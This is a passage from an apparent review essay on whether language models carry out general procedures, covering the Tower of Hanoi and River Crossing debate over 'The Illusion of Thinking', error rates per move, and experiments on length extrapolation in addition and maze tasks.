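*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus largely wrote, attributes the failures to the design of the experiments. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek could write. The original River Crossing tests also included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they did very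 well in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, and a score of zero on an impossible puzzle shows nothing about the model. The output limit explains less of the collapse, because the Tower of Hanoi solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that the models ended their answers before they reached the limit, and cites one that stopped to avoid a very long answer.

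Writing a program also tests something different from listing the moves. The program for 15 disks is the same as the program for 3 with one number changed, so a larger puzzle is no harder. Programs for this puzzle are also common, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that the training data probably contained them. The result shows that the models can write a general algorithm, but not that they can carry it out.

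In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with 6 or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because the models made wrong moves early. With 8 disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. At a constant error rate consistent with that, a model would solve the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on it. The error rate per move therefore seems to rise with the number of disks.

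Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. The shortest solution for 12 disks starts with the same 1,023 moves as the solution for 10, and the first 100 of these don't move the largest disks. A model reliably running the standard procedure should have been about as accurate on the opening moves in both cases. This difference is better evidence against a general procedure than the collapse, although it comes from one model.

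One possible cause is that the models lost track of where the disks were. Lawsen notes that, on large puzzles, they listed the moves directly without recording the position after each. In one example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B made the first 22 moves of a 7-disk puzzle correctly and then placed disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and wrote that it had finished at move 63, the number of moves needed for 6 disks, although 7 disks take 127.

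Later experiments try to separate these causes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeats the River Crossing tests using only solvable puzzles. A puzzle is solvable with at most five pairs if the boat holds three, and with any number of pairs if it holds four. The original failures with three pairs were on solvable puzzles, so this change doesn't affect them. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and requires them to write the position after every move, which distinguishes a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position. In one condition, each prompt contains only the current position and asks for one move. If a model succeeded there but failed in one long answer, its problem would be tracking the position rather than the rule.

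### Borrowing length from a related task

Even a complete list of the sums in a model's training data might not give the right training range for addition. In *Extrapolation by Association*, networks trained on sums of up to 16 digits could add longer numbers if they also trained on a related task of up to 32 digits, such as subtraction or adding without carrying.

Longer inputs alone did not have this effect. When the other task was to copy the first number, the network did not add longer numbers correctly, although the layout was the same. As addition improved, the networks also relied on increasingly similar attention heads for addition and subtraction, which suggests that they were reusing part of the method they had learned for the other task.

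Accuracy stayed low on sums longer than 32 digits, a range neither task covered, so the networks had not learned a procedure that works at every length. The gain was strongest when the longest related problems were no more than about twice as long as the longest sums. It also varied between five random seeds. Accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated during training, while accuracy on sums of up to 16 digits remained stable.

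The same kind of transfer occurred in mazes. Networks that learned to trace a path through mazes of up to 32 places did better on larger mazes if they also learned to find shortest paths in mazes of up to 64 places.

Pretraining on ordinary text can also extend the range of problem lengths a model can handle. The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM-360M, a small open model pretrained on text and code, from versions saved at different stages of its pretraining. Later versions did better, after fine-tuning, on sums and mazes longer than those in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored close to zero on reversed sums, so it had not simply learned this task from its pretraining text. It had learned something reusable from that text, but the experiment doesn't show what.

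A model such as GPT-5 could have practised steps of addition through subtraction, tables with aligned columns and code that handles long numbers. So if it adds 40-digit numbers correctly, we can't judge how far it has extrapolated by the longest sum in its training data alone. The relevant range also includes the lengths of every task that shares a step with addition.

### What tests on such models can still show

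Some conclusions don't require knowing the training data. There are about $8 \times 10^{39}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model that gets nearly all random 20-digit sums right cannot have memorised them and must be combining smaller pieces. To find out whether those pieces form a general procedure, researchers still have to vary the carry chains as well as the number of digits.

Even when the training data are unknown, a wrong answer shows that the model doesn't follow a correct procedure at every length under the conditions of the test. If the training text probably included sums of the tested length, the failure is stronger evidence than one by a network trained only on short sums, because it probably wasn't caused by an unfamiliar length. The conclusion has to state the test conditions, because GPT-5 without reasoning, GPT-5 with reasoning and a model that can run code are three different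 systems. When the model can run code, a test on long sums mostly measures whether it does so and copies the result correctly.

Comparisons within one model can help identify the cause of an error even when the model's training range is unknown. Researchers can keep the length fixed and vary the carries, or keep the problems fixed and separate the digits with spaces. *Close enough?* separated the digits for Llama 3.2 so that each became its own token, but the model was still right on only 25% of products. Grouping digits into tokens therefore doesn't alone explain its poor multiplication.

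Researchers can also fine-tune the model on a task whose inputs it has never seen. In the SmolLM experiment, the symbols for places in the maze were new, so the researchers knew the longest maze the model had trained on. Solving longer mazes was therefore extrapolation on that task, even though part of the ability came from pretraining. Comparing the fine-tuned model with a network of the same architecture trained from scratch would show how much pretraining contributed.
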